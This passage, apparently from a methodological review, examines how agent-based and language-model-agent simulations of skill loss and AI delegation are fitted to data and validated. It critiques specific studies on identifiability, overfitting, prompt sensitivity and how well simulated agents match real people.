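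*J*(*θ*) = *g*ᵀ*Wg*

where *W* is a table of weights that gives precise measurements more influence. If the moments are independent, *J* is simply the sum of (gap / standard error)².

| | Data | Standard error | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI after three years | 20% | 2 | 26% | 21% |
| Fall in the labour share, in points | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| *J* | | | 9.16 | 1.69 |

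The computer starts with a guess for *θ*, runs the model with perhaps 50 seeds, averages the moments and calculates *J*. It then changes *θ* a little, reruns the model with the same seeds, and repeats this until no change reduces *J*. Setting B fits best here, but with two parameters and two moments, some setting can usually match both moments almost perfectly. A low *J* is evidence for the model only if there are more moments than parameters.

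Simulated moments yield a single best setting, whereas Bayesian methods yield a probability for every setting. They start from a prior, which states how plausible each *θ* was before anyone looked at the data *y*, and update it with Bayes's theorem:

*p*(*θ* | *y*) = *p*(*y* | *θ*) *p*(*θ*) / *p*(*y*)

The likelihood, *p*(*y* | *θ*), is the probability that the model with settings *θ* would produce exactly the observed data. Nobody can write it down for a large agent-based model, because it depends on every chance meeting between agents. The modeller can instead draw 100,000 settings from the prior, run the model with each one and keep the 500 whose output is closest to the data. The distribution of those 500 settings approximates the updated probabilities, but the other 99.5 per cent of the runs are discarded.

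Neural networks can fit a model with fewer wasted simulations. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) uses two such methods. In neural posterior estimation, a network trains on the output of many simulations and learns to give high probability to the parameters that produced each output. The modeller then feeds it the real data. In neural ratio estimation, the network receives one output with several parameter settings and learns to pick out the setting that generated it. Its scores show how much the data should raise or lower the prior probability of each setting.

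A surrogate is a fast approximation of the simulation. The modeller runs the full model at, say, 500 settings and trains a statistical model to predict the results. The modeller then uses this surrogate to search millions of settings and reruns the full model at the most promising ones. Surrogates work poorly near a tipping point. If half the runs end with people fully skilled and half with people fully dependent, a surrogate trained on averages will predict a skill of 0.5, which no run produces. Simulated moments can fail in the same way because they also average over seeds.

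Formal estimation is still uncommon. Of the 11 macroeconomic models or model families that Wiese and colleagues compare, including their own, only four have formally estimated parameters. Wiese and colleagues prefer neural methods because a 2024 comparison by Joel Dyer and colleagues found them faster and more accurate than older techniques. Dyer and the economist Doyne Farmer worked on both papers, so a comparison by another group would be welcome. Wiese and colleagues tested two neural methods, and neither was consistently better.

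### Forecasting real economies

Forecasting is a tougher test of a model than reproducing stylised facts. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review, traces data-driven models back to a 1974 model by the economist Barbara Bergmann, which fitted American statistics from 1967 to 1970. It names the Austrian model as the most influential so far. Poledna and colleagues found that the Austrian model's forecasts could compete with those of standard statistical models and of the equilibrium models that central banks use. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), a software package for such models, lists later applications to migration, heat stress and crises in the euro area.

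Wiese and colleagues ran the Austrian model for 38 countries and compared it with their own new model, which adds housing, more detailed households and seven fitted parameters. They used both models to forecast from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017. The benchmark is AR(1), a simple statistical rule that predicts each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's. The table compares errors in forecasts one year ahead with those of the benchmark, and the ranges cover the two neural methods.

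| | Austrian model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 9% larger | 43–44% smaller |
| Inflation | 2% smaller | 50–53% smaller |
| Household consumption | 19% larger | 38–43% smaller |
| Government consumption | 1% larger | 59% smaller |
| Investment | 28% smaller | 57–59% smaller |

The Austrian model's poor result for GDP does not necessarily contradict its earlier success. The model now had to cover 37 more countries, and Wiese and colleagues measured the error of each simulated history separately instead of averaging the histories first, which penalises a model whose runs vary a lot. The new model's advantage is large, but the comparison does not show how much of it comes from fitting rather than from better rules and data. A separate statistical test favoured the new model in about 65 per cent of cases, a less decisive result than the table suggests.

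Three of the seven fitted parameters are switches that let firms form their own expectations of growth and adjust prices to their own demand and costs. In every country, the best fit had all three off. Firms then rely on shared forecasts for their industry and for inflation, so part of the model's accuracy may come from these statistical forecasts and not from interactions between firms that differ. This is discouraging for a study of human influence, which depends on such differences.

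A much simpler model can also forecast well in some conditions. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) uses about 2,000 simulated workers and one table of what each industry buys from the others. Simulated firms start up, trade and go bankrupt until the economy reproduces the table, and the next 12 simulated months are the forecast. For Austrian growth, the average error is 1.22 percentage points over nine years and 0.42 in the five years without a crisis, compared with 0.48 for the best professional forecaster. However, forecasters do not know in advance which years will be free of crises, and the same method overestimates German growth by an average of 3.7 points.

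Jaraiz describes the model as having no estimated parameters, but it still has parameters whose values were chosen instead of fitted. For example, prices move by half a per cent a month, and firms aim to hold two and a half months' sales in stock. Choosing these values prevents overfitting but does not make them correct. Jaraiz also discards runs in which unemployment exceeds 20 per cent or output falls too far below its real level. That is reasonable when forecasting Austria in an ordinary year, but in a simulation of gradual disempowerment the discarded runs might be the most important.

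These tests cover at most three years in economies where AI did little of the work. Passing them is good evidence that a model has the right starting state and sensible short-run behaviour. They cannot show whether its delegation rules are right, because a model with no delegation could also pass.

### When different parameters fit equally well

Identifiability is whether we can use the data to distinguish one set of parameter values from another. Suppose the share of their skill that people lose each year equals a decay rate multiplied by their delegation level, and a study finds that accountants lose 1 per cent of their skill a year.

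| | Slow decay | Fast decay |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate at full delegation | 2% a year | 5% a year |
| Delegation level now | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loss now | 1% a year | 1% a year |
| Skill left after 30 years of full delegation | 55% | 21% |

Both explanations fit the study perfectly, and testing ten thousand more accountants would only make the 1 per cent estimate more precise. Under the method of simulated moments, a curve of settings would have the same *J*. A Bayesian method would spread its probability along that curve, and the prior would determine which part looked most likely.

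Measuring the growth of delegation does not necessarily separate the two explanations. If delegation doubles in both cases, to 1.0 and 0.4, the loss doubles to 2 per cent in both. An index of AI use, such as the number of subscriptions, cannot distinguish them because it tracks the growth of delegation but not its level. The modeller needs to know what share of their work people delegate. An experiment could distinguish the explanations by having some accountants delegate everything for a year, after which they would have lost either 2 or 5 per cent of their skill.

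Comparing a parameter's distribution before and after fitting shows how much the data contributed. Wiese and colleagues estimate how far a shortage of workers makes firms lower their production targets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before fitting, they treated every value as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of 0.29. For Austria, fitting reduced the standard deviation to about 0.14, around an estimate of 0.53. The data ruled out the extremes, but a wide range of behaviour remains possible, so a policy simulation should draw values from that range instead of using only 0.53.

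### Skill loss in four fields

The skill models face this problem in full. Huang and Vishnoi avoid it by offering their equations as a description of qualitative behaviour, not as a calibrated model. Park and colleagues do fit theirs, beginning with one observation from each of four fields. They calculate the forgetting rate as

*β* = −ln(1 − decline) / *t*

where *t* is the length of exposure to the technology.

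| Field | Decline | Exposure | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 a session |
| Endoscopy with AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 a week |
| Navigation with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 a month |
| Flying with autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 a month |

A formula with one free number can always reproduce one observation, so these matches do not test the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, but they consider it a strength that the same equations work in all four fields. However, the formula includes only forgetting and leaves out learning and the choice to delegate, which together produce the tipping point, so any model with exponential decay would fit just as well. The fitted rate also includes the delegation level, so it is the product from the accountants' example, not the decay rate itself.

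Park and colleagues say that the endoscopy and aviation rates differ by a factor of about 25, but the endoscopy rate is per session and the aviation rate is per month. Converted to months, the endoscopy rate is about 0.085, more than 40 times the aviation rate. The simulations use a forgetting rate of 0.03 per step, but the length of a step is unspecified, so a run of 200 steps could represent about four years if a step is a week or nearly 17 if it is a month.

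Some of the declines do not measure lost skill. Students who practised with GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than students who practised without it, so they may have learned less rather than forgotten what they knew. The navigation figure comes from a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory, and a correlation does not show the size of a decline. For pilots, Park and colleagues treat a 38 per cent failure rate on certain tasks as a 38 per cent loss of skill, but a pilot who narrowly fails may have lost very little. The endoscopy study, which measured how often 19 experienced doctors found growths before and after using AI, comes closest to the measurement required for the model.

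### School tests in 15 countries

Park and colleagues also fit the skill equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. They use internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. With two free parameters, the equation accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in the seven average scores, but any learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 fits about equally well.

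One reason is that scores fell while adoption rose, so the series mainly shows the balance between learning and forgetting. Raising both the learning rate and the forgetting rate can give a similar balance. The scale is probably another reason. If the fit treats the 2003 average as full skill, skill never falls below 0.94, leaving so little room for improvement that the learning rate hardly matters. On the scale that Park and colleagues use for the larger data set, where a score of 500 means a skill of 0.64, a learning rate of 0.1 would have raised scores by about 18 points a year at first, which the data would easily have ruled out.

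The larger data set has 102 scores from 15 countries. Adoption ranges from 2 per cent in Indonesia in 2003 to 97 per cent in Sweden, so the equation predicts mostly learning in some places and mostly forgetting in others. This contrast lets Park and colleagues estimate a learning rate of 0.013, with a plausible range of 0.008 to 0.038, and a forgetting rate of 0.004. They report that the equation explains 94.6 per cent of the variation with only three parameters, which are the two rates and a scale that converts skill into test points.

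The count of three parameters leaves out the countries' starting levels. The equation gives only a rate of change, so it needs an initial skill level for each country, and Park and colleagues do not explain how they chose these values. If every country started at the same level, Indonesia, with little internet to erode its skills, would score above Sweden, but it actually scores more than 100 points lower. The fit therefore almost certainly uses each country's first score, or something equivalent, as an input.

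Counting these inputs as parameters reverses the comparison with rival models. Park and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion, where lower values are better and each parameter adds a penalty of about 4.6 when there are 102 observations. Their model's value is 521, compared with 547 for exponential decay and 541 for a separate straight line in each country, but the rivals' values already include the penalty for their countries' starting levels. Fifteen more parameters would raise the value for Park and colleagues' model to about 590, the worst of the three. They argue that a shared maximum score makes separate starting levels unnecessary, but a maximum does not determine where each country starts.

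Most of the 94.6 per cent comes from lasting differences between countries. The published statistics imply that the scores have a standard deviation of about 52 points. If every country had fallen steadily by 28 points, like the OECD average, that decline would account for only about 3 per cent of the variation. Each country's usual level would probably explain more than 90 per cent without any theory of skill. The exponential model, which has a level for each country and one shared rate of decline, explains 96.1 per cent without using internet adoption data.

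Park and colleagues' model has an implied typical error of about 12 points, more than two fifths of the 28-point fall it is meant to explain. Scores fell by 17 of those points between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. Park and colleagues rightly say that their analysis cannot establish a cause. A more informative test would fit the model to scores up to 2015 and check whether it predicts later scores better than assuming that each country's score stays the same.

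Even a successful test would leave the forgetting rate uncertain, because internet adoption doesn't measure how much work people delegate. At the fitted rate of 0.004 a year, a population that delegated everything would take about 173 years to lose half its skill. But if pupils in a country with 90 per cent adoption delegated only 9 per cent of their mathematics, the forgetting rate would have to be about ten times higher to produce the same loss, and full delegation would halve skill in about 17 years. The test scores are consistent with both rates, as was the accountants' 1 per cent.

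The school data also do not test the delegation equation, because the fit takes adoption from the data instead of predicting it. The tipping point near an AI capability of 0.85 therefore still follows from the model's assumptions, and Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis.

### Supplying the path of AI capability

Park and colleagues place real AI systems on their scale using four tests, which cover general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. They divide a system's score on each test by the score of human experts, cap the result at 1, and average the four results. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57, GPT-4 gets 0.86, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, gets 0.96. By this measure, AI crossed the tipping point in March 2023.

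That date depends on the choice of tests. GPT-4 would score 0.93 without the programming test. Park and colleagues calculate that correcting a disputed bar exam result would put the score at 0.83, just below the threshold. With harder tests, the score would have crossed the threshold later. The measure also saturates, because no system can score above 1. A simulation that used it to represent AI capability over time would show almost no progress after 2025, even as AI took over work that it could not do before.

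The data for human skill and AI capability also use different scales. The model subtracts skill from capability to set how fast people delegate, so both must be on the same scale. In the school data, a skill of 1 means a PISA score of 787, while in the AI comparison, 1 means an expert's result on a professional exam. Subtracting one from the other therefore has no clear meaning. A firm's decision to delegate also depends on cost, reliability and who is liable for mistakes, which exams do not measure.

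A measure based on task length would saturate later than exam scores. Suppose half of an accountant's tasks take less than an hour, 80 per cent less than a day and 95 per cent less than a month. As AI progresses from hour-long to day-long and then month-long tasks, the share of the accountant's tasks it can do rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, although its exam scores might not change. The modeller would still need real data on task lengths, and would have to assume that AI that succeeds on test tasks would also succeed on real ones.

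Past data cannot determine the future path of AI capability, however it is measured. Park and colleagues hold capability constant within each run, and Wossnig has automation follow a fixed schedule. Modellers would do better to run several paths and report the results for each. They should also keep the path separate from the fitted parameters. Otherwise, readers could mistake a model's fit to past skill losses for evidence that its forecast of AI progress is right.

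### Fitting language-model agents to people

Modellers can fit a language-model agent to an individual by putting information about that person in the agent's prompt. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each agent one person's transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person.

People do not always give the same answer twice, so the study compared each agent's accuracy with how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers and the agent matches 68 per cent, the agent scores 68/80, or 85 per cent. The agents' average score was also 85 per cent on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes. This doesn't show that the agents would behave like their originals in new situations, which would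 have to be tested separately.

Surveys provide less detail about each person but cover far more people. For a simulation of consumer confidence, Zhang and colleagues take 5,000 American households from a government survey of income. That survey has no questions about optimism or trust, so they estimate each household's attitudes from the answers of similar people in the General Social Survey. The simulated population has a realistic mix of incomes and attitudes, but no simulated household corresponds to a real one. If optimistic people delegate more than others with the same income and education, the estimates will reflect this only by chance.

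Modellers can put behavioural records, such as purchases or posts, into the prompt or use them to retrain the language model. Retraining adjusts the model so that the choices people made become more probable. This is possible because a language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give. A single agent therefore has an explicit likelihood, which a whole simulated society lacks. The simulated society can still fit poorly, because small errors in how agents respond to each other may build up over many rounds, and data on isolated choices cannot correct them.

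Fitting the society as a whole takes a lot of computation. Wiese and colleagues used a million samples for each of eight combinations of their switches, which is infeasible when one run takes billions of tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust a few numbers outside the language model. Their consumer-confidence simulation blends the agents' answers with the previous month's official index, using a weight fitted to six months of data. In their American tests, removing this blend raises the average error from 1.36 to 2.53 points, so much of the simulation's accuracy comes from the previous month's index. Removing the households' individual characteristics raises the error further, to 3.48, which suggests that the simulated people also improve the accuracy.

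A fitted population may add little accuracy. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues use 300 simulated firms to estimate an American index of manufacturing activity over 32 months that the language model could not have seen in training. The average error is 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for assuming that the index stays the same as last month. They credit the simulated survey with this 0.002-point improvement, which is far too small to support any conclusion. The simulation also predicts the direction of change correctly in 17 of 29 months (58.6 per cent), two more than market forecasts (51.7 per cent).

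In a third case, Zhang and colleagues used 600 simulated consumers to reproduce the market shares of car brands in Germany to within 0.44 percentage points, but they corrected the simulated shares with the real registration figures before the comparison. They describe the result as a reconstruction, not a forecast. Such a correction would be especially misleading in a study of human influence, because it could pull the simulated delegation level back to the observed one every month and hide that the agents would otherwise delegate everything or nothing.

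Interviews, surveys and records also describe people as they are now. Two agents could give identical answers about AI today, yet one might keep its habits for decades while the other copies its colleagues within a year. To capture this difference, modellers need data on the same people at several times, ideally before and after their work changed. A modeller could interview accountants when their firm introduces AI and again two years later, fit the agents to the first interview only, and compare how much the agents later delegate to AI with how much the accountants did.

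## Checking simulated behaviour against real people

An agent that repeats a person's survey answers may still trade, vote or argue quite unlike them, so modellers have to check behaviour as well as answers. Verification tests whether the program does what its author intended. Validation tests whether the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. Both can apply to a single agent or to the whole society. For a simulation of accountants who hand work to AI, the four checks might be:

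| | One accountant | The whole profession |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Nobody uses software that their firm has not bought | Every fee a client pays arrives in some firm's account |
| Validation | Agents delegate the same tasks as the real accountants they represent | AI spreads between firms as fast as it does in the real country |

A program can pass both checks in the top row and still implement a mistaken theory of accountants. A plausible result also doesn't prove that the code is correct. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a review of simulations with language-model agents, notes that some findings from older agent-based models turned out to come from software bugs.

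Accurate individuals do not guarantee an accurate society either. Suppose every simulated accountant reacts exactly as a real one would, but the program shows them news only about firms that have adopted AI. The simulated profession will then adopt AI faster than the real one would, even though each accountant would pass any test of individual behaviour. Li and Tao add that many real policies work by changing what people see, what they may do and what they gain from it. A simulation made up only of conversations can represent such a policy only as an extra line in the prompt. Unrealistic individuals can also produce a realistic society. AI-Work's agents, for example, chose at random and still reproduced two well-known regularities of labour markets.

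### Believable agents and accurate ones

In March 2025, Larooij and Törnberg searched a research database, followed up references, and selected 35 studies that used several interacting language-model agents to reproduce human social behaviour. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective assessment, and 15 used nothing else. In some, people judged whether the agents were believable, or tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones. In others, the researchers argued that their results resembled a familiar social pattern, or had one language model judge the output of another. A single person classified the studies, and practice may have improved since, so the exact counts matter less than the general reliance on subjective assessment.

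Believability is weak evidence because untrained readers are bad at recognising machine-written text. In studies that made numerical comparisons, the agents' messages were often longer, more polite and more articulate than people's. Believability may also be irrelevant to what a simulation is testing. In a simulation of how a ranking algorithm changes what people share, a realistic writing style is almost no evidence that the sharing is realistic. Larooij and Törnberg instead ask for operational validity, meaning that a model's output is accurate enough for the model's stated purpose.

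Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for simulating people with language models in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. Their best evidence is a 2024 test in which GPT-4 predicted the average treatment effects in 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. They report that its predictions captured 91 per cent of the variation in these effects after an adjustment for measurement error. In another study, a language model retrained on data from 160 experiments outperformed existing models of human cognition. Anthis and colleagues conclude that simulations are ready for pilot and exploratory studies, in which finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms.

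The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they draw on different evidence. In the successes that Anthis and colleagues cite, each simulated person responds alone. Larooij and Törnberg left out such work, including the study of 1,052 interviewed Americans, because its agents do not interact. There are therefore encouraging results for simulations of individuals, but simulations of societies have been poorly validated. A simulation of human influence depends on both, since it starts from individual attitudes and then lets people and AI systems affect each other for years.

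Predicting an average effect is also easier than predicting what one person will do. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested three small language models on 650 real users in each of three languages. Each model received up to 29 of a user's earlier replies to posts or articles and predicted the next one. The earlier replies worked better than written biographies, which became redundant once the researchers retrained the models on other users' replies.

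In Luxembourgish, however, retraining improved the form of the predictions but made their meaning less accurate. One model's replies went from three times the correct length to only 8 per cent too long, but moved slightly further from what the users had meant. In an English example, someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user sympathised, but the retrained model predicted "You should be grateful you have a job." A judge who asked only whether this sounded like social media would have accepted it. Larger models would probably score better, but Schwager and colleagues have identified an error that a believability test cannot detect in a model of any size.

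### Thirty simulated months and thirty real ones

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) make one of the most careful comparisons of a simulated society with a real one. They simulated a technology forum on Voat, a Reddit-like website, 30 times for 30 simulated days each, and compared the runs with 30 separate months of the real forum. Each agent had an age, education, political leaning, interests and a tendency towards toxic language, but no memory of its own. At each turn it could do nothing or take one of two randomly drawn actions, such as commenting or reading. The team chose an uncensored language model because ordinary ones tend to be too polite for such a forum.

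| Monthly average | Simulated | Real | Difference | Do the 99% intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 | +3% | Yes |
| New threads | 593 | 569 | +4% | Yes |
| Users active per day | 37.3 | 32.7 | +14% | Yes |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | +23% | No |
| Average thread size | 2.53 | 2.25 | +12% | No |
| Toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.143 | 0.119 | +20% | No |

The matches are less impressive than they look because the team used ten other months of the same forum to set how many users there were, how quickly they came and went, and how often they posted. Those months averaged 576 users and 618 new threads, so the simulation was likely to end up near the right numbers. The excess of comments is a more serious failure because the team also used these data, which averaged 665 comments a month, to help set the odds of commenting, and the agents still wrote 904.

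Overlapping intervals are also a loose standard. The number of daily users is 14 per cent too high but counts as a match, because the real number varied so much from month to month, while thread size is only 12 per cent too high and counts as a mismatch. Tomašević and colleagues acknowledge that an overlap shows only coarse agreement. It would be better to decide in advance how large an error is acceptable for the study's purpose.

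Judging by the width of the intervals, the numbers of users, threads and comments varied four to six times as much between months on the real forum as between runs of the simulated one. This is partly because every run used the same settings, whereas the real months span several years. Still, anyone who estimated from the spread of the runs how unusual a month could be would be far too confident.

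Averaging the toxicity scores hides two opposite errors. Simulated opening posts were 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, but simulated comments were only 0.85 times as toxic. The agents were already hostile in their opening posts, whereas real users were hostile mostly in their replies.

The simulation seems to have done much better on topics, since 99.6 per cent of its topics had a counterpart in the real forum. But a good result was almost inevitable, because the agents got their interests from a list of technology themes and their links from the forum itself. The score also does not measure how many real topics the simulation missed. A typical run produced 24 topics, while a much larger sample of real threads contained 140.

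For a study of influence, the worst mismatch is that the most active users dominate the simulated forum much less than the real one. In a typical real month, the most active 1 per cent of users started about 30 per cent of the threads, compared with 5 per cent in the simulation. Real users also returned more often to people they had already talked to. If AI accounts displaced the few people who set a community's agenda, its culture could change a great deal, but the simulated forum has hardly any such people. The probable causes are the limit on each agent's activity and the agents' lack of memory, both of which modellers could change. The study tests whether language-model agents can stand in for an online community, which is only one part of simulating human influence, and it does not measure that influence.

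### How known distortions would bias a study of influence

Language models give the typical answer too often. In one game, two players each pick a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the other player. Anthis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's choices varied widely, with a median of 17, while language models almost always picked 19 or 20. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which compared average behaviour with human data. Only nine of those also checked the spread, and seven of the nine found less variety among agents than among people.

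Too little variety among simulated agents can reverse an outcome even when their average is right. In Granovetter's example of a protest, each of 100 people joins once a certain number of others have joined. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, and everyone ends up joining. If everyone instead had the average threshold of 49.5, nobody would start. Uniform agents can also produce a false tipping point. When people differ in how good AI has to be before they rely on it, delegation rises gradually as AI improves, but identical agents all switch at once. Wu and colleagues advise researchers whose agents vary too little to claim only broad collective patterns, not exact proportions. Even broad patterns may be too much to claim here, because uniform agents would get them wrong in both examples.

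Small changes in how a prompt is written can have large effects on agents' behaviour. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and described the same character to them as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. With GPT-5.2, changing only the format moved the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, with 30 runs for each format. The same change moved another model's rate by one point.

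The choice of language model also matters. Swapping it changed every measured outcome in the Pokhara town. Wu and colleagues cite one study in which language models kept cooperating with partners that betrayed them up to 30 per cent of the time, and another in which they never forgave a betrayal.

Sensitivity to wording is a particular problem for the rerun measure of influence, because researchers usually change what language-model agents want by rewriting their prompts. Suppose AI's share of the work falls by eight percentage points after a rewrite that makes the simulated people want AI to do less. If just turning the original sentences into bullet points lowers the share by six points, much of the apparent influence may come from the formatting. Each rerun therefore needs a placebo rewrite that changes the prompt's wording but not what the agents want.

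Training also makes language models agreeable, since developers want helpful assistants and users tend to reward agreement. Anthis and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 was more trusting than people were and, unlike people, obeyed a simple instruction to trust the other player. The resulting bias in a study of influence would depend on whom the agreeable agents represent.

| Role | Likely error | Effect on the result |
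|---|---|---|
| Workers and customers | They accept AI advice too readily | Delegation rises too fast |
| Citizens | They rarely protest | Resistance looks weak |
| Officials | They grant what voters ask for | Elections look too powerful |
| AI systems | They give way to people | Human influence looks too secure |

If one language model plays all four roles, its errors may partly cancel, but modellers can't assume they do. Anthis and colleagues suggest asking the model to predict, as an expert would, what a particular person will do, instead of asking it to play that person. A modeller could run both versions and see whether delegation differs between them.

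Language models are also trained on a great deal of social science, so a simulated society that reproduces a famous finding may just be repeating training data. Larooij and Törnberg call this data leakage. It undermines comparison with well-known social patterns, which was a main form of validation in 14 of the 35 studies they reviewed. Removing names and places from the prompts does not fully solve the problem, because a language model can often still identify the case.

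Language models trained since January 2025, when Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, may also have learned the hypothesis itself, including the steps by which people are supposed to lose influence. A simulated parliament that follows those steps therefore adds little support for the hypothesis. Modellers could repeat the simulation with a language model trained before 2025, although it would be less capable. They could also invent institutions that have the same incentives as governments and AI companies but resemble nothing in the literature.

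### What a study should report

Larooij and Törnberg say that a study should at least test the behaviour the model is meant to inform, compare it with data from people, and report several runs, with checks on important parameters where feasible. Ye and colleagues build on the last requirement by matching the amount of testing to the claim. An exploratory study should at least show that its result does not depend on one prompt, seed or language model. A study that claims to explain why something happens should also vary the agents' memory, their interactions, their environment and how it measures the outcome. Claims about policy need the most testing, because readers may mistake simulated effects for predictions.

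Some of these variations should be real changes to the design, such as a different social network, which altered polarisation in a second simulation by Ye and colleagues. Others should be changes that aren't expected to affect the results, such as reordering equivalent instructions. The report should then list what the researchers varied, which results held, which changed and what they left untested. A claim about policy, such as that compulsory practice preserves human control, would need the fullest audit.

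Twenty versions of a simulation may agree on a wrong result because they all leave out the same thing. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, therefore separate a model's ability to reproduce a pattern from the plausibility of how it does so. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way. To explain a pattern, researchers have to define it precisely, state which parts of the simulation correspond to which real causes, and support those links with evidence. Zhao and colleagues turn these requirements into a four-level scale and a checklist.

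Measuring human influence in a simulation requires a plausible mechanism, even if the goal is not to explain anything. An influence score is an estimate of how outcomes would change if people's wishes were different. Zhao and colleagues argue that models that merely reproduce a pattern cannot be used to answer such what-if questions, because they lack the relevant causes. For instance, a simulation could match the past spread of AI perfectly if its firms simply followed the historical trend. People's influence score would then be zero, but only because nothing in the simulation responds to their wishes.

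Language-model agents make this requirement hard to meet because nobody can fully trace why they make a decision. Anthis and colleagues warn that agents may match human behaviour through processes unlike human thought. On personality tests, for example, language models reproduced broad patterns but did worse on individual questions. Modellers can reduce this uncertainty by changing one influence on a decision at a time and comparing how agents and people respond. If real accountants delegate less when they become liable for errors, and much less when a colleague has been sued, the agents' delegation should fall by a similar amount in each case.

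### Why 900 agents can be nine observations

Agents in the same run share a history, so if an early scandal turns a simulated town against AI, a thousand later refusals may all stem from that one event. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how interaction changes agents that start out almost identical. Each run contained eight copies of one language model, which differed only in a private document about how to divide a budget. In some runs the agents discussed the budget for 30 rounds, and in others they did not talk. They took a short personality test before and after. On a scale from 0 to 20, their answers shifted by an average of 1.68 points if they had talked and 0.76 if they had not. A second budget problem gave almost the same difference.

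Most of the extra shift did not require company. When agents spent the same number of steps writing private notes, their answers shifted by 1.45 points, and the remaining gap between social and solitary agents could be due to chance. A shift also does not in itself make agents dependent on each other, since all eight could drift in different directions. The usual measure of dependence is the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, which is the fraction of the variation between agents that comes from differences between runs. With *k* agents in each run, treating them as independent overstates the effective sample size by a factor of

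1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

The largest correlation that Zheng and colleagues report is 0.129, which gives a factor of 1.9 for eight agents, but it comes from runs in which the agents never talked. In the runs with conversation, the factors were 1.0 and 1.2. Estimates from five to eight runs are very uncertain, so the study does not establish how strongly agents become correlated when they interact. Zheng and colleagues are still right to count each interacting population as one observation, because agents that can affect each other are not separate trials.

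Suppose researchers simulate a society of 100 agents nine times. In six runs every agent ends up dependent on AI, and in the other three every agent keeps its skills. Only the nine runs are independent, so the results are compatible with any probability of dependence from about 30 to 93 per cent, and the researchers can't tell whether dependence is the more likely outcome. If they treated all 900 agents as independent, they would get a misleadingly narrow range of 64 to 70 per cent.

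Runs usually differ less than this. Suppose instead that the average delegation level is 60 per cent, individual levels have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and *ρ* is 0.1.

| | Treating agents as independent | Treating runs as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 900 | 9 |
| Standard error, in points | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 95% interval | 58–62% | 52–68% |

The factor is now 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, and the standard error is multiplied by the square root of that factor. With eight agents in each run, the same correlation would give a factor of 1.7. Putting 10,000 agents in each of the nine runs would reduce the standard error only from 3.3 to 3.2 points, whereas 36 runs of 100 agents would halve it. More runs are therefore usually a better use of a fixed budget than more agents, unless the research question requires a large population.

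### A sequence of tests

A study of how accountants hand work to AI could order its tests so that passing each one makes the next worth running. Checks of the simulation's internal consistency come first because they are easy to run and a bug would invalidate every later test. Every payment must have a recipient, and nobody can work more hours than the week contains. If the study measures influence, the score must also fall to zero when people's wishes are disconnected from the rest of the program.

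The researchers would then test individual behaviour. They could give each agent a record of one accountant's past decisions and compare its next decisions with the accountant's, including which tasks it delegates, how often it checks the results and whether it notices errors. They should compare the spread as well as the average, and repeat the test with reworded prompts and a second language model. The agents also have to predict the accountants' decisions more accurately than a simple rule, such as assuming that each accountant delegates as much as last month.

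For the profession as a whole, only patterns the researchers did not use to fit the model count as evidence. If they chose the parameters to match the number of firms using AI, they could test the model on the gap between large and small firms, the fees clients pay and the number of trainees firms hire. They would need many runs, a margin of error chosen in advance and a control version whose agents act at random. The control version should fail the test.

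The final test is whether the simulation can reproduce the known effect of a real intervention. For example, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. The researchers could start the simulation earlier that year, remove the chatbot for the same weeks and compare the change in the agents' work with records from Italian firms and similar firms abroad. They would have to fix all settings before looking at those records. A recent language model's training data might also include accounts of the episode. An accountancy firm could avoid that second problem by withdrawing its AI tool from randomly chosen offices and keeping the results private until the simulation had produced its predictions. Of the four tests, this one most closely matches the what-if question behind an influence score, although a few weeks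 without a tool provide little evidence for claims about decades.

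## Testing claims about decades ahead

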